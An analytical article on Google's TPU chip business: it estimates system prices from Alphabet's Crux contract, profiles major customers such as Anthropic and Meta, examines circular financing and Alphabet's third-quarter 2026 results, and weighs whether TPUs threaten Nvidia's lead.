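*Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Alphabet's quarterly filing puts its contract with Crux at $16.8 billion, which allows a rough estimate of the price of a TPU system. If the contract covers exactly the 500 megawatts planned for 2027, Google is charging about $34 billion per gigawatt. If the systems are TPU 8t or 8i, which need roughly 1.1 to 1.8 kilowatts per chip with overheads, 500 megawatts is enough for 280,000 to 450,000 chips. The price per chip would then be about $37,000 to $60,000, including its share of the hosts, network and software.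 Both assumptions could be wrong, since neither company has disclosed the chip generation or the quantity.

### The main customers

Kurian told investors on October 28 that Google Cloud had "100 significant TPU customers" or more. Twelve days later, Vahdat wrote of "nearly 100 customers", including frontier labs, trading firms, retailers and universities. They may have counted differently. A few of those customers account for most of the capacity Google has announced.

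**Anthropic** is the largest publicly known TPU customer. In October 2025, it announced a plan to use up to a million TPUs. Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, mentioned the plan a few days later in Alphabet's *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025). Anthropic valued the deal at tens of billions of dollars and expected it to bring well over a gigawatt of capacity online in 2026. That is consistent with the earlier estimate of about 960 watts per Ironwood chip, since a million of them would draw nearly a gigawatt before cooling. Vahdat and Lohmeyer confirmed in November 2025 that Anthropic trains and serves its Claude models on TPUs.

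In April 2026, Anthropic agreed with Google and Broadcom to take several more gigawatts of next-generation TPU capacity, starting in 2027. Later that month, Google agreed to invest up to $40 billion in Anthropic, with $10 billion up front and the rest if Anthropic meets performance targets. Anthropic also uses Amazon's Trainium chips and Nvidia's GPUs, so it can shift some of its work if TPUs arrive late or cost too much.

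**Meta** signed a multi-year TPU deal with Google Cloud worth billions of dollars, according to press reports from April 2026. By early December it was close to two much larger deals: a five-year lease of about 375 megawatts of TPUs from Crux, and an agreement directly with Google Cloud. Each could be worth tens of billions of dollars, but the terms could still change (Faisal 2026, *Meta Nears Deal to Lease 375MW of Google TPUs*).

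The Crux lease alone would take up 75% of the venture's planned capacity for 2027. It would reassure Crux's banks, because Meta can pay the rent from its large advertising business, but it would make the venture depend heavily on one tenant. If Meta paid $20 billion over the five years, the rent would be about $1.20 per hour for each kilowatt, or $1.30 to $2.20 per hour for each TPU 8 chip.

Meta might not use all of this capacity itself. 财联社's *AI算力需求持续火爆！Meta据称接近达成两笔大单 价值均达数百亿美元* (2026) reports that Meta has been exploring a cloud business that would rent surplus computing power to other companies. Some investors had taken those plans as a sign that Meta had bought too much. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, denied this and said outside demand was very strong.

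**Citadel Securities**, a trading firm, uses Ironwood for quantitative research, which shows that TPUs have uses outside AI labs. According to Google Cloud's product page, the firm's workloads run two to four times as fast at 30% lower cost. If the 30% refers to the cost of each job, the new system costs 1.4 to 2.8 times as much per hour as the old one but finishes each job in a quarter to half the time. Google Cloud gives neither the size of the installation nor the hardware it replaced, so these figures don't show how Ironwood compares with a current Nvidia system.

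Google Cloud's other examples are smaller. Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, trains its models twice as fast on TPUs at no additional cost. Lightricks, which makes video software, has completed 40% more training steps per day since moving a 13-billion-parameter model to JAX on TPUs. ServerNews reported in late October that OpenAI planned to buy Google's chips to depend less on Nvidia.

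### Suppliers that fund their customers

Google invests in Anthropic, and Anthropic pays Google for computing, so part of Google's cloud revenue may be its own money coming back. The added revenue helps justify a higher share price for Alphabet, and Anthropic's growth raises the value of Google's stake. Both could rise this way without enough paying end users. If investors then stopped funding Anthropic, Google would lose sales and investment value at the same time.

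Defenders of these deals reply that the investment pays for only part of the computing, and that the customers have real users. The first point has some support. At the $34 billion per gigawatt estimated from the Crux contract, Google's full $40 billion would buy little more than one gigawatt of systems, and Anthropic has committed to several. Most of the money therefore has to come from Anthropic's revenue or from other investors. But other investors' money also depends on confidence in AI, so it would not remove the worry.

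Crux's financing is only partly circular. Google owns part of Crux, which is buying Google's TPUs, but Blackstone and the banks provide most of the cash. If Meta becomes the main tenant, the rent will come from a company that was very profitable before the AI boom.

Chips were so scarce in 2026 that Google could have sold the same TPUs to someone else, which is the other common reply, but this would stop being true in a downturn, when Google would need other buyers. Google's obligations would also grow in a downturn. According to Rijo, its filing lists $98.5 billion of backstops and guarantees for other companies' data centres and power equipment, under which Google has to pay if the tenants don't. Only some of these are likely to involve TPU customers, but a fall in demand for AI computing could reduce Google's revenue and make the guarantees fall due at the same time.

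### The third quarter of 2026

Alphabet reported its results for July to September on October 28. Google Cloud's revenue rose 103% from a year earlier to $30.7 billion, its fastest growth ever, and Kurian called sales of TPU systems "a meaningful contributor". Alphabet's shares nevertheless fell about 12% the next day, wiping out more than $500 billion of market value. The forecasts in ServerNews' *Alphabet не оправдала ожиданий инвесторов по выручке и прибыли* (2026) show why:

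| | Reported | Analysts' forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud revenue | $30.7 billion | $29.15 billion |
| Google Cloud operating income | $11.1 billion | $9.75 billion |
| Alphabet revenue | $127.58 billion | $128.22 billion |
| Alphabet operating income | $40.58 billion | $43.19 billion |
| Adjusted earnings per share | $2.67 | $3.02 |
| Free cash flow | −$9.07 billion | $2.7 billion |

Alphabet's cloud business did better than analysts expected, while search and advertising did worse. Free cash flow, the cash left after investment, was negative for the second quarter in a row. Before those two quarters, Alphabet had not reported a negative one in 22 years as a public company. Its long-term debt had risen from $21.6 billion to $125.1 billion in a year. Management said capital spending, expected to reach $195 billion to $205 billion in 2026, would rise significantly in 2027. ServerNews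 puts the 2027 figure at more than $300 billion.

Investors were therefore worried about the cost of Alphabet's wider expansion, but they were not rejecting the TPU business, which is part of it. Losses on equity securities also hurt Alphabet's profit. Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) gives a net loss of $8.66 billion on these securities, compared with a gain of $10.73 billion a year earlier. That $19.4 billion swing is more than twice the fall in net income.

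Google doesn't publish its revenue from TPU systems, but cloud growth rates allow a guess. Pichai (2026) told investors in *Q2 2026 earnings call* that cloud revenue grew 82% in the second quarter. If cloud revenue excluding system sales had grown at that rate again in the third quarter, it would have been $27.6 billion, leaving about $3.1 billion for TPU systems, or a tenth of the total. The true figure could be well below that, because Kurian said growth without system sales was also "very, very strong". Revenue from TPU systems doesn't include the TPUs that customers rent in Google's cloud.

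In July, management said it expected TPU sales to start small in 2026 and bring in much more revenue in 2027. It also warned of short-term pressure on Google Cloud's margins. Google Cloud's operating margin rose to 36% in the third quarter from 24% a year earlier, but the pressure may appear when Google delivers more systems.

Signed contracts suggest that the growth will continue. Google Cloud's backlog, the revenue it has under contract but hasn't yet recorded, had reached $561 billion. Google expects to record more than 55% of that, or at least $309 billion, within two years. That averages nearly $39 billion per quarter before any new business. The Crux contract makes up about 3% of the backlog.

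Thomas Monteiro, an analyst at Investing.com, objected instead that Alphabet now earns more by selling AI capacity to its competitors than by using it itself, and that this helps the competitors' assistants and agents compete with Gemini. Google limits the damage by supplying its own frontier work first, but its own products still can't use the TPUs that go to Anthropic or OpenAI.

### Whether TPUs threaten Nvidia's lead

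Nvidia is far ahead by revenue. In the quarter that ended in October 2025, it took in $57.0 billion, including $51.2 billion from data centres. A year later, Google Cloud's entire revenue, including storage, databases and office software, was 60% of that data-centre figure, and TPU systems brought in perhaps 6% of it.

Revenue overstates Nvidia's lead over Google because Google uses many of its TPUs itself and records no sale for them. Nvidia also charges high margins, so a dollar spent on its chips buys less computing than a dollar spent making TPUs. Estimates of computing capacity avoid both problems. The research group Epoch AI estimated that at the end of 2025, Google held about a quarter of the world's AI computing power, more than any other company, and that most of Google's share was in TPUs. Nvidia's chips supplied around 60% of the world total.

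TrendForce, a market research firm, forecast in January 2026 that servers with GPUs would make up about 70% of AI server shipments that year, and servers with custom chips about 28%. The custom-chip figure includes Amazon's and Meta's chips as well as Google's, so the TPU share is smaller. These estimates predate TPU 8, but they show that Google was already a major producer of AI computing but still a minor seller of AI hardware.

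Supply limits how quickly this can change. Each TPU needs HBM and advanced packaging, and Google competes with Nvidia for both. Morgan Stanley forecast in 2025 that Nvidia would take about 60% of TSMC's main type of advanced packaging in 2026, and that Broadcom, which packages TPUs and chips for other customers, would get about 15%. Even if many of Nvidia's customers had wanted to switch to TPUs in 2026, Google couldn't have supplied them all.

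Google can't meet all of its own needs with TPUs. It agreed to pay SpaceX about $920 million per month from October 2026 to June 2029 to use roughly 110,000 Nvidia chips, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Pay SpaceX $920 Million A Month For Nvidia GPU Capacity* (2026). That is about $30 billion in total, or $11.50 per chip per hour. Google's management described such outside capacity as a temporary way to serve large cloud customers, expensive in the short term but worthwhile in the long term. The deal suggests that Google has few spare TPUs, although some of those customers may need Nvidia chips for their software.

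So far, large buyers are mostly using TPUs alongside their Nvidia systems, not as replacements for them. Anthropic's commitment and Meta's planned leases show that companies able to choose any chip will use TPUs on a very large scale. Even Oracle, which competes with Google in cloud computing, expects its customers to ask for TPUs. But when Oracle added them, it also expanded its use of Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems to several gigawatts, and it plans to offer chips from Cerebras and SambaNova (罗, in *甲骨文扩大与英伟达的芯片供应协议，将首次采用谷歌TPU芯片，扩充云端芯片阵容*).

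TPUs have already reduced Nvidia's bargaining power with the biggest AI developers, who now have a credible alternative. They are still far from replacing Nvidia as the main supplier to everyone else. At $34 billion per gigawatt, Google would have to sell about 1.5 gigawatts of TPU systems every quarter to match Nvidia's quarterly data-centre revenue from late 2025. That is three times the capacity Crux plans to have for all of 2027.
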